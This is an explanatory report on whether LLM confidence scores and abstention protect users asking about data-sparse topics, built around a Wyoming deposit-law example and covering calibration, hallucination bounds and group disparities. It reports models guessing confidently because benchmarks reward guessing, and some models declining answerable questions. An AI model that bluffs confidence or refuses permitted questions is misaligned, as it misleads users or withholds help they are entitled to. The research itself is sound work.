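# Do AI Confidence Scores and Abstention Protect Users Where Training Data Is Thin?

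## What would confidence and abstention have to do to protect a user?

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing, its training data. A data-sparse region is a set of questions whose subject, place or language appears rarely in that data, such as the tenancy law of a small state, a minority language, or a disease with few patients. Models make more errors on these questions, and their wrong answers read as fluently as their right ones. Researchers and developers have proposed two safeguards. A model can attach a confidence to its answer, which is a number estimating how likely the answer is to be right. It can also abstain, which means declining to answer because the answer may be wrong. Both safeguards usually rely on signals from the same model that makes the errors, so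 the thin data that leads to the errors may also make the signals unreliable.

### A tenant in Wyoming

Suppose a tenant who has moved out of a flat in Wyoming, the least populous US state, asks a chatbot how long the landlord has to return the deposit. Wyoming Courts' *Instructions for Request for Return of Deposit in Wyoming* (2025) reprints the statute, which allows 30 days from the end of the tenancy or 15 days from when the landlord receives the tenant's new address, whichever is later, and another 30 days if there is damage. New York allows 14 days, according to the Thomson Reuters Institute. Vermont also allows 14 days, and a landlord who misses that deadline loses the right to keep any of the deposit, according to Vermont Statutes Online's *Security deposits* as it stood after the 2024 session.

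A model trained on far more text about New York than about Wyoming could easily answer "14 days". A tenant who believed that and sued on day 20 would be suing before the landlord was late. A Wyoming court can order a tenant who sues unreasonably and loses to pay the landlord's court costs.

People do bring such questions to chatbots. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) reports on a UK survey that the legal charity ran with the Administrative Fairness Lab. Of the 1,428 people with a recent legal dispute, 233 had used a chatbot for help. One of them had typed, "My landlord is claiming for all of my deposit".

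A useful warning would appear on the Wyoming answer but not the New York one, if the model is reliable about New York. It would identify the doubtful part (the number of days), explain why it is doubtful (deposit rules differ by state, and the model has little data on Wyoming) and point to the statute. Explaining the doubt is the hardest part. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that models should explain why they are uncertain, but concedes that explaining even an ordinary prediction remains difficult.

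The standing notice that AI can make mistakes does none of this. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants rated the influence of AI disclaimers at 3.24, almost the same as disclaimers in finance (3.27) and medicine (3.23), and some found the content more believable because they took the notice as a sign of honesty. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises earlier experiments and finds that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour.

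Users may not supply the doubt that an AI fails to express. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered hard questions about visual details in films and could always decline. The researchers chose details that online text barely mentions, so the AI advice was nearly always wrong. In the first study, people without the AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people with access to it. In a later study, with no money at stake, people without the AI got 28% right and reported an average confidence of 29.6, while those who could consult it got 10% right and reported 75.9. Film trivia is very different from housing law, and the experiments were designed to produce bad advice. Still, these users did not notice the bad advice, which also becomes common where training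 data is thin.

Wording that conveys confidence can help users if it reflects a reliable confidence score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people judge answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all since superseded. Participants, who saw only the text, overestimated its accuracy and trusted longer explanations more, even when the added length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, participants estimated accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

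### Three sources of confidence

That internal confidence came from token probabilities. At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities because more numbers below one are multiplied together, so researchers often adjust for length by taking the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens.

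A second way is to ask. The prompt requests a percentage, and the model states one along with its answer.

The third is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the sampled answers agree. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method called semantic entropy, which first groups the answers by meaning, so that "30 days" and "thirty days after you leave" count as the same answer. Two answers share a group if each implies the other. The method then measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups. However, *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that a consistent answer can be consistently wrong. For example, ten samples might all give New York's 14 days.

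The three kinds of confidence can differ, even on the same answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) collects comparisons with differing results. In one, stated confidence does better than sampled probabilities; in another, agreement among samples does better than stated confidence; and in a third, token probabilities do better for less common questions. The paper then shows that the best measure can depend on how researchers set up the comparison. A claim that "confidence works" is therefore incomplete without the kind of confidence used.

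### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) write this as P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p, where f(X) is the confidence in an answer and Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This must hold for every confidence level p that the model uses.

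The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts N answers into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If one bin holds 200 of 1,000 answers, with average confidence of 90% and accuracy of 70%, it adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the total. The total depends somewhat on where the analyst draws the bins.

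Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the same amount to every confidence score makes a well-calibrated model miscalibrated but doesn't change its AUROC. A model that always says 70% and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) use this example in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* to distinguish calibration from the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. They also looked through the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any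 of them.

A user might learn little about Wyoming even from a published figure. For example, a model might state 80% confidence on each of 1,000 questions, 900 of them common and 100 rare.

| Questions | Number | Right | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 765 | 85% | 80% | +5 points |
| Rare | 100 | 35 | 35% | 80% | −45 points |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 80% | 0 |

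Every answer falls into one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 80%, so the ECE is zero. The common questions contribute 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points of underconfidence, which cancel the 0.1 × 45 = 4.5 points of overconfidence from the rare ones. Anyone who asks a rare question faces a 65% chance of error, although the stated confidence implies 20%. Measuring the size of the gap for each group separately and then taking the weighted average would have given 9 points.

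The ECE misses the grouping loss here, which arises when cases share a confidence score but differ in their true chance of being right. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) study this loss in *Beyond calibration*. They give the example of a calibrated cancer-risk score of 60% that covers one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which a fifth do. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), includes the grouping loss. For the 1,000 questions, the Brier score is 0.16. Calibration error contributes nothing to it, while the difference in accuracy between common and rare questions contributes 0.0225, of which nine-tenths comes from the 100 rare ones.

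The numbers in the table are invented, but a real model has shown the same pattern. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured its confidence by the agreement among its repeated answers. Confidence was close to accuracy over the whole set, but less reliable for people to whom few Wikipedia pages link. The differences by nationality were larger, with satisfactory calibration for Americans and French people and very poor calibration for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Detommaso and colleagues make the same point with questions about state capitals and requests for academic citations. A model can be perfectly calibrated on average across the two while being underconfident on the capitals and overconfident on the citations.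 Their remedy, multicalibration, requires calibration within each of many named and possibly overlapping groups as well as on average.

Confidence scores can be calibrated on the rare questions and still not show which answers are wrong. Suppose an engineer resets the confidence on all 100 rare questions to 35%. The ECE for those questions alone is now zero, with no cancelling, and the tenant at least learns that the answer is probably wrong. But the 35 right answers have the same score as the 65 wrong ones, so no cutoff can separate them. With a cutoff at 30%, the system gives all 100 answers, including the 65 errors. Raising the cutoff to 40% withholds them all, including the 35 right ones.

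A model with the opposite fault might give 95% confidence to each of the 35 right answers and 85% to each of the 65 wrong ones. These scores rank every right answer above every wrong one, but a product with its cutoff at 80%, which may be sensible for common questions, would still show users all 65 wrong answers.

In practice, some confidence scores barely rank right answers above wrong ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

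### Declining to answer, and declining for other reasons

Cutoffs like these are used in selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence clears a threshold and otherwise abstains or passes the case to a person. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard measures. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right, and selective error is the share that are wrong. Full-coverage accuracy is the system's accuracy when it answers every question.

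All of these can differ by group. If a threshold lets through 20 of the 100 rare questions and 15 of those answers are right, coverage on rare questions is 20% and selective error is 25%, down from 65%. The other 80 people get no answer, although 20 of them would have received a right one. Averages can be misleading here too, since Jones and colleagues found that abstaining more often can raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups.

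Abstention in this sense differs from a safety refusal, where the system declines a request because its developer's rules class it as harmful or disallowed. Researchers use the term loosely. According to *Improving LLM Reliability through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (2026), the well-known survey *Know Your Limits* also counts refusals based on human values as abstention.

Knowledge refusals and safety refusals can look identical to a user, and they overlap inside the model. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set has one prompt about something fictional or otherwise unsupported, another in near-identical words about something real and sensitive, and an answerable twin for each. In six models, the shift in internal activity from the answerable twin to the refused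 prompt ran in similar directions for both kinds of refusal. The cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where the directions were closest, where 1 means the same direction. A classifier fitted to safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one fitted to knowledge refusals managed only 58 to 63% on safety refusals. Training can also make the two interfere. Models taught safety refusal first and knowledge refusal second lost a good deal of general capability and factual accuracy.

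The tenant's question falls on this boundary. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that groups "unqualified advice" with safety-type refusals, alongside hate speech and help with crime. A chatbot that says it cannot give legal advice may well say the same about New York, where its answer could have been right. That reply doesn't indicate whether an answer would be wrong, so counting it as abstention confuses a rule about topics with a sense of the model's limits. The same work treats unclear questions as a separate case. If the tenant never names the state, the chatbot needs to ask which one it is.

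### Four conditions

For the Wyoming tenant to be safer because of confidence and abstention, four things have to hold.

1. Confidence must rank errors within the region. Among the answers about Wyoming, the wrong ones must tend to carry lower confidence than the right ones. A good AUROC over all fifty states doesn't establish this, because a score can earn it just by marking Wyoming lower than New York.

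2. Its values must mean the same there as elsewhere. Products commonly apply one threshold to everybody, and a reader has one idea of what 80% means.

3. The model or the system around it must act on the number, by abstaining, hedging, looking up the statute or handing the case to a person. The incentives often run the other way: Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to the finding that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help a model's score.

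4. The person who gets no answer must not end up worse off. In the UK survey only 6% of chatbot users had relied on the chatbot alone, and the average user drew on 3.7 sources, as JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* sets out, so most had somewhere else to turn. They were less likely than other people to have consulted a solicitor, though (33.9% against 44.6%). In Wyoming the renter has 30 days from the end of the tenancy to tell the landlord where to send the money. A reply that declines and names the court's own form costs the tenant a few minutes, whereas a bare refusal may use up some of those days.

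## Why do models misjudge what they know where data is thin?

Confidence scores can identify errors where data is thin only if something in the model differs between answers it has learned and answers it is making up. Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Thin data leads to errors in pretraining, but much of the overconfidence seems to come from post-training.

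### How thin data leads to errors

Some facts can't be worked out from a rule the way the sum of two numbers can. Birthdays are the standard example, because knowing a million of them doesn't help you predict the next one. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) call these arbitrary facts and ask how often a base model will get them wrong even if every document in its training data is true.

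Their answer uses an estimator that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose the training data contains 10,000 statements of somebody's birthday, and 2,000 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the data. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining data lacks that person's birthday. The removed statement is much like a new one, so about 20% of new birthday statements should also be about people whose birthday the data lacks. The share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, called the singleton rate, therefore estimates how much the data leaves out.

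A base model imitates the statistics of its training text. If a fifth of new birthday statements are about people missing from that text, a model that imitates well will produce such statements about a fifth of the time. Nearly all of these will be false, because the text doesn't contain the dates. The model need not get singletons wrong, since it may well reproduce a fact that appeared only once in training. The number of singletons only indicates how many other facts never appeared.

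Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to questions and answers, and to training data in which some of the answers are "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E_c| is the number of possible wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures a weak form of miscalibration. It compares how often the model's output and real text contain statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if the two frequencies differ, the model could improve its predictions by scaling those statements' probabilities up or down.

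With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million training examples and δ = 0, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method can get the error rate down to about 20% in this case, so the bound is close to the best possible. The bound falls to about 8% with a million examples, and with 10,000 it is negative and therefore uninformative.

The proof assumes that the right answer to each question is drawn at random, independently of the others, that the training data has no mistakes, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training data contains. Mistakes in the data or an unfamiliar mix of questions would tend to raise the error rate, while patterns among the facts would lower it. For example, legislatures tend to set deposit deadlines at round numbers of days or weeks.

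The bound also depends on the kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala contrast posts about what somebody had for lunch, half of which might appear only once, with the titles of academic articles, which are repeated in CVs and indexes. A calibrated base model would make up about half of its statements about lunches, but there is no statistical reason for it to make up titles. Models do invent titles, so there must be other causes, such as limited capacity to store training data. Wyoming's deposit rule appears in the statute, the court's form and various legal guides, so it is more like the titles than the lunches, and the theorem doesn't imply that a model must get it wrong.

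The theorem also allows a finished product to avoid errors. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and says "I don't know" to everything else, makes no errors. Its output no longer resembles ordinary text, so its δ is large and the bound does not rule out zero errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

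More importantly for users, the bound applies to errors, not overconfidence. A base model that spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates will nearly always be wrong about an unknown birthday, but its confidence of 1/365 exactly matches its chance of being right. A threshold on token probability would catch all of these errors. If finished models are overconfident about rare facts, missing data alone can't be the reason.

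### The reward for guessing

One possible cause is the way developers grade models. Benchmarks usually give points only for right answers, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another model grades answers from 1 to 10, and the grading guide suggests that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer with made-up details.

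They propose subtracting t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer and stating the threshold t in the question's instructions. The average score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that would put the break-even point at two-thirds.)

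The change matters most for rare questions. In the invented example from the previous section, a model got 765 of 900 common questions right but only 35 of 100 rare ones.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 800 | 200 | 0 | 800 | 200 |
| Decline the rare questions | 765 | 135 | 100 | 765 | 360 |

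Under ordinary grading, a developer whose model declines the rare questions loses 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, which can easily lower its leaderboard rank. With the penalty, the developer gains 160 points by declining the same questions. Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

The same four researchers returned to the argument in *Nature* in April 2026, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The argument about scores is simple arithmetic and hard to dispute. It is less clear how much of today's guessing it explains, because the 2025 paper doesn't compare a model trained with the penalty to one trained without it. A penalty in the instructions also helps only if the model can estimate p reasonably well. A model that gives 80% confidence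 to rare answers that are right 35% of the time will keep giving those answers and lose the 160 points.

### Confident errors after post-training

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions, using five pairs of open models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each answered 22,267 factual questions from PopQA, which is generated from a database and includes many questions about obscure subjects, and TriviaQA, which is written by trivia enthusiasts. They measured confidence as the length-adjusted token probability and defined a confident error as a wrong answer with confidence of at least 95%.

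The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and the post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061. In each pair, the post-trained version made 10 to 35 times as many as its base model. ECE also rose, from 0.02–0.10 to 0.26–0.40. Confident errors were most common for moderately obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month.

The multipliers overstate the change for users, because post-training also produced many more confident answers that were right. The share of confident answers that are wrong matters more to someone relying on a high score, and for Mistral-7B it rose from 4% to 25%. Confidence of 95% or more was therefore roughly accurate in the base model but badly misleading in the post-trained version, which is the one people would use.

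Part of the increase came from the chat format. When Huang and colleagues gave the post-trained models the questions as plain text, confident errors fell but were still 4 to 14 times as frequent as in the base models. They also tested Tülu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1 whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The base model made 63 confident errors. The count rose to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It reached 621 after preference training, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better, and 852 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

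Huang and colleagues blame much of this misjudgment on preference training. Its standard objective rewards a wider gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one, however wide the gap already is. A model with no knowledge favouring either answer can still widen the gap by pushing its final scores further apart. Preference training can't be the whole explanation, because confident errors had already quadrupled in Tülu 3 before it began, and extra preference training on Qwen3-8B did not produce a runaway gap.

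The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Confident errors in Qwen3-8B rise 35-fold in one table and 10-fold in another. Post-training lowers accuracy by 8 to 11 points in the main results but raises it by a similar amount or more in a breakdown by question set. Confident errors rise several-fold in every version, so the direction looks reliable, but the exact multipliers deserve little weight. Similarly, OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, found that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that reinforcement learning made it less so.

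There is also evidence of the opposite effect. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of work on rare facts, reports that post-training can teach a model to hedge or abstain on obscure questions, because wrong answers reduce its reward. Huang and colleagues couldn't have detected this in their main experiment, because the prompt asked for "only the entity name" and gave the model no way to express doubt. In a separate test, they told a post-trained model to say "I do not know" if it was unsure. That removed under 6% of the confident errors, but also about 35% of the confident right answers. The model became more cautious in general, but not much better at choosing when to be cautious.

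Asking repeatedly didn't help much either. When Huang and colleagues drew ten more samples for each confident error, the model repeated about 70% of the errors, naming the same wrong person or place. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the samples agree in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but 0.51, barely better than chance, for post-trained ones.

### Popular answers in place of rare ones

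A model that lacks a fact still has to produce something, and its guesses follow patterns. Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters a little for each piece of text, so a common fact gets many consistent adjustments, while a rare one gets a few that later text may overwrite. Badhe and colleagues explain that a model can often do better in training by predicting a generic continuation than the specific rare name. Rare names also tend to be split into several tokens, which makes them harder to learn as units.

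In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Qwen2.5-32B, who directed particular films, who performed particular songs and where particular basketball players were born. They measured the popularity of a person or place by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of the question and the model's answer, a measure called co-occurrence.

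Roughly 40 to 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers, depending on the question set, were more popular than the true answer, and 20 to 40% co-occurred with the subject more often than the true answer did. For example, the model might name a better-known director or the film's producer. The pattern was strongest for basketball players' birthplaces, where the models were least accurate. Wrong answers there were concentrated in a few famous cities, with only about 13 distinct answers per 100 errors. Films were a partial exception, because the typical wrong director was less popular than the right one.

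The models were also more confident in wrong answers about films and songs when the answer co-occurred more often with the subject. The correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.66 across the six models, after controlling for the popularity of the subject and the answer. They were no smaller in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 than in the 7-billion-parameter version. A model's confidence thus seems to partly reflect how often two names appear together, whether or not they have the relation the question asks about.

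If the same pattern holds for the Wyoming tenant's question, the model could assign high confidence to "14 days" because the phrase so often appears near "security deposit". This is a guess, since Ni and colleagues studied only people, places and works. Their results are also correlations, and they used Wikipedia as a stand-in for training data they couldn't see.

Co-occurrence also stopped predicting confidence where the data was thinnest. For the basketball questions, the correlation among wrong answers was between −0.10 and 0.04. Most players and cities appear together in at most one article, so co-occurrence varied little. Combining co-occurrence with the model's own confidence raised the share of answers correctly judged right or wrong from 82% to 90% for films, but only from 69% to 70% for basketball. A correction based on popularity may therefore help most with moderately rare facts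 and least with very rare ones.

### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

Studies of models' internal activity suggest one way a familiar name can lead to an unfounded answer. Researchers can break this activity into features, which are patterns that tend to become active for one kind of input. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) found features in Google's Gemma 2 models that become active for people, films, songs and cities the model knows about, and other features that become active for ones it doesn't. Strengthening the "unknown" features made the model decline questions about things it knew, while strengthening the "known" features made it invent details about things it didn't know.

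Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. This works well for a famous athlete, whose name comes with plenty of facts, and for an invented name, which leaves the default features active. It can fail for names that are familiar but come with few facts. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he had not written. Anthropic suggests that his familiar name suppressed the default features even though the model had no specific paper to name.

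This account would fit the finding that confident errors peak among moderately obscure subjects, which models know well enough to recognise but not to answer questions about. If the account is right, the tenant is also at risk, because "Wyoming", "landlord" and "deposit" are all familiar words and only the number that links them is rare. Neither study tested legal questions, though.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked more broadly at the decision to answer, in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model wrote its first word, they compared its highest score for a token that would begin an answer with its highest score for one that would begin a phrase such as "Unsure". The model then answered or abstained in line with the higher score about 98% of the time. The difference between the scores also separated answerable from unanswerable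 questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81. Even so, the score for answering was higher on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

To find the parts of the model responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each one and trained the gates to widen the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions. They then applied pressure to open all the gates, and separately to close them all, and noted which ones resisted. About 5% of the parts in a typical model had gates that did. The parts that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining were mostly in the last fifth, where they often failed to outweigh the signal towards answering that had already built up.

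Strengthening the parts for answering by a factor of ten almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but the model still answered many unanswerable questions even when the parts for abstaining were strengthened by a factor of a thousand. A small classifier that read the individual parts made the right decision about whether to answer 12 percentage points more often than the model did, and it cut unnecessary abstentions from 32% of answerable questions to 13%. The model therefore contained useful information about whether to answer that was lost before it reached the output.

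These experiments used questions that nobody could answer, such as those with no settled answer or with a necessary document removed. The Wyoming question has a definite answer that the model may have failed to learn, and Nguyen and colleagues say that their study doesn't cover such cases. A model might detect a missing document much more easily than a gap in its own memory.

Huang and colleagues examined gaps in memory by checking 500 confident errors from each of two post-trained models to see where the first token of the true answer ranked among all possible next tokens. On TriviaQA, which covers more common knowledge, the median rank was 6 for Mistral-7B and 5 for Qwen-8B. On PopQA, which covers rarer subjects, it was 42 for Mistral-7B and 16 for Qwen-8B. That token was outside the top 100 in about a third of Mistral-7B's confident errors on PopQA and a fifth of Qwen-8B's. The two datasets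 also differ in style, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

When a model missed a common question, the right answer was often among its other likely answers, so a second guess might find it, but on rare questions the right answer was frequently not among them. Drawing more samples at an ordinary level of randomness produced the right answer in no more than about 7% of attempts, averaged over both sets. A product that lets the model try again when it seems unsure would therefore mostly get another wrong answer.

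A model's internal activity can carry some sign that an answer is wrong even when the model doesn't have the right one. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of versions of Mistral-7B, using 2,000 confident right answers and 2,000 confident errors. The classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.8 in the later layers, even after ten rounds of preference training. But the answers came from a mix of common and rare questions, so part of that score could have come from just telling the two kinds apart. Confidence based on how rare a question is would mark the Wyoming answer as doubtful whether it was 14 days or 30.

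## How can abstaining on uncertain cases widen the gap between groups?

Withholding answers below a confidence threshold improves the accuracy of a group's remaining answers only if its wrong answers fall below the threshold more often than its right ones. This may not hold for the group where the model makes the most errors, even though that group has the most to gain. If it doesn't, the threshold improves only other groups' answers, and the gap widens.

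Suppose a system answers 900 questions from group A with 80% accuracy and 100 from group B with 50% accuracy. Its developer then adds a confidence threshold below which the system abstains. In group A, 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones pass the threshold. In group B, the confidence scores are unrelated to whether an answer is right, so half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones pass.

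| | Group A, no threshold | Group A, threshold | Group B, no threshold | Group B, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 720 | 576 | 50 | 25 |
| Wrong answers given | 180 | 36 | 50 | 25 |
| Questions declined | 0 | 288 | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy of the answers given | 80% | 94% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of all questions answered wrongly | 20% | 4% | 50% | 25% |

The threshold raises overall accuracy from 77% to 91%, but group B's accuracy doesn't change, and the gap between the groups grows from 30 points to 44. Group B asks a tenth of the questions, yet its share of the wrong answers rises from 22% to 41%. A developer who checks only overall accuracy will miss this and think the threshold is a success.

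The last row of the table is more favourable. Declining a question can never add a wrong answer, so fewer people in both groups get one, and the gap between the groups' shares of people given wrong answers narrows from 30 points to 21. A regulator counting misled people could fairly conclude that the threshold has helped group B. But an answer given to someone in group B is still as likely to be wrong as right, and they may trust it more if they know that the system declines when it is unsure.

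### Five datasets with misleading cues

Jones and colleagues looked for this effect in small image and text classifiers, which choose between two or three labels instead of writing text. They used five public datasets in which a misleading cue usually goes with the right label. One is a set of chest X-rays, where the task is to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, so a classifier can do well just by looking for the drain. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no drain, some of whom may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

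The researchers formed a group from each combination of label and cue, such as blond men, and called the group with the lowest accuracy when the classifier answered every case the worst group. The classifiers had no access to group membership.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Smallest group in the training data | Worst group's accuracy as coverage fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | Blond men: 1,387 of 162,770 | Fell |
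| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Land or water background | Waterbirds on land: 56 of 4,795 | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Pleural effusion or not | Drain or other support device | Effusion without a device: 5,467 of 112,100 | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of Christian identity | Toxic comments with a mention: 2,446 of 269,038 | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Words such as "never" | Sentences that follow, with such words: 1,521 of 206,175 | Rose slowly |

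Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. On CelebA, however, the classifier's more confident answers about the worst group were more likely to be wrong. On three other datasets, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. According to a Stanford AI Lab summary, it never gained more than 10 points until coverage was so low that the estimates became noisy. On MultiNLI, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% as average coverage fell from 100% to 50%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. Accuracy rose for every group, but the gap between the two worst groups grew from 12 points to 20.

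In these results, confidence is the softmax probability of the chosen label. Jones and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier ten times with random parts switched off and treats an answer as confident if its probability barely changes between runs. The patterns were similar and, if anything, slightly worse.

To see how much of the problem came from the way abstentions fell across groups, the researchers built a group-agnostic reference. At each threshold it gives as many right and wrong answers as the real classifier, but draws them at random from all the answers that the classifier would get right or wrong at full coverage. If r is the share of all right answers that clear the threshold and w is the share of all wrong ones, a group with full-coverage accuracy A would then have a selective accuracy of

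$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A\,r}{A\,r + (1-A)\,w}$$

In the invented example, r is 601/770, or 78%, and w is 61/230, or 27%. Group B would get about 39 right answers and 13 wrong ones, so its accuracy would be 75%, compared with 92% for group A. The gap would shrink from 30 points to under 18, with the same overall accuracy of 91%. Another allocation, which the researchers call the Robin Hood reference, favors the worst group even more. It keeps right answers from the worst group first and wrong answers from the best group first. This could give group B 50 right answers and 5 wrong ones, which would put both groups at about 91%.

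The real classifiers did substantially worse for the worst group than even the group-agnostic reference. Nobody could deploy either reference, since building one requires knowing the right answers, but they show that an overall accuracy of 91% is compatible with no gap between groups or a gap of 44 points.

### Margins and the 50% line

Jones and colleagues explain these patterns with the margin, which is the confidence in an answer if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. For two labels, they define confidence as

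$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where p is the probability of the chosen label. A coin toss (p = 50%) has a confidence of 0, and p = 88% has a confidence of about 1. A wrong answer given at 88% therefore has a margin of −1. Setting a threshold τ removes every answer with a margin between −τ and τ. If F(x) is the share of answers with a margin of at most x, the accuracy of what remains is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)+F(-\tau)}$$

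When the confidence threshold rises slightly, the system withholds a few more of the answers it had been giving, some right and some wrong. Accuracy on the rest goes up if it withholds a larger fraction of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which accuracy never reverses direction as the threshold rises. The distribution of margins must be symmetric around its mean μ and left-log-concave, meaning that log F is concave up to μ. Many familiar distributions qualify, including the normal distribution and an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread. Under these conditions, as the threshold rises, accuracy never falls if A(0), the full-coverage accuracy, is at least 50%, and never rises if A(0) is below 50%.

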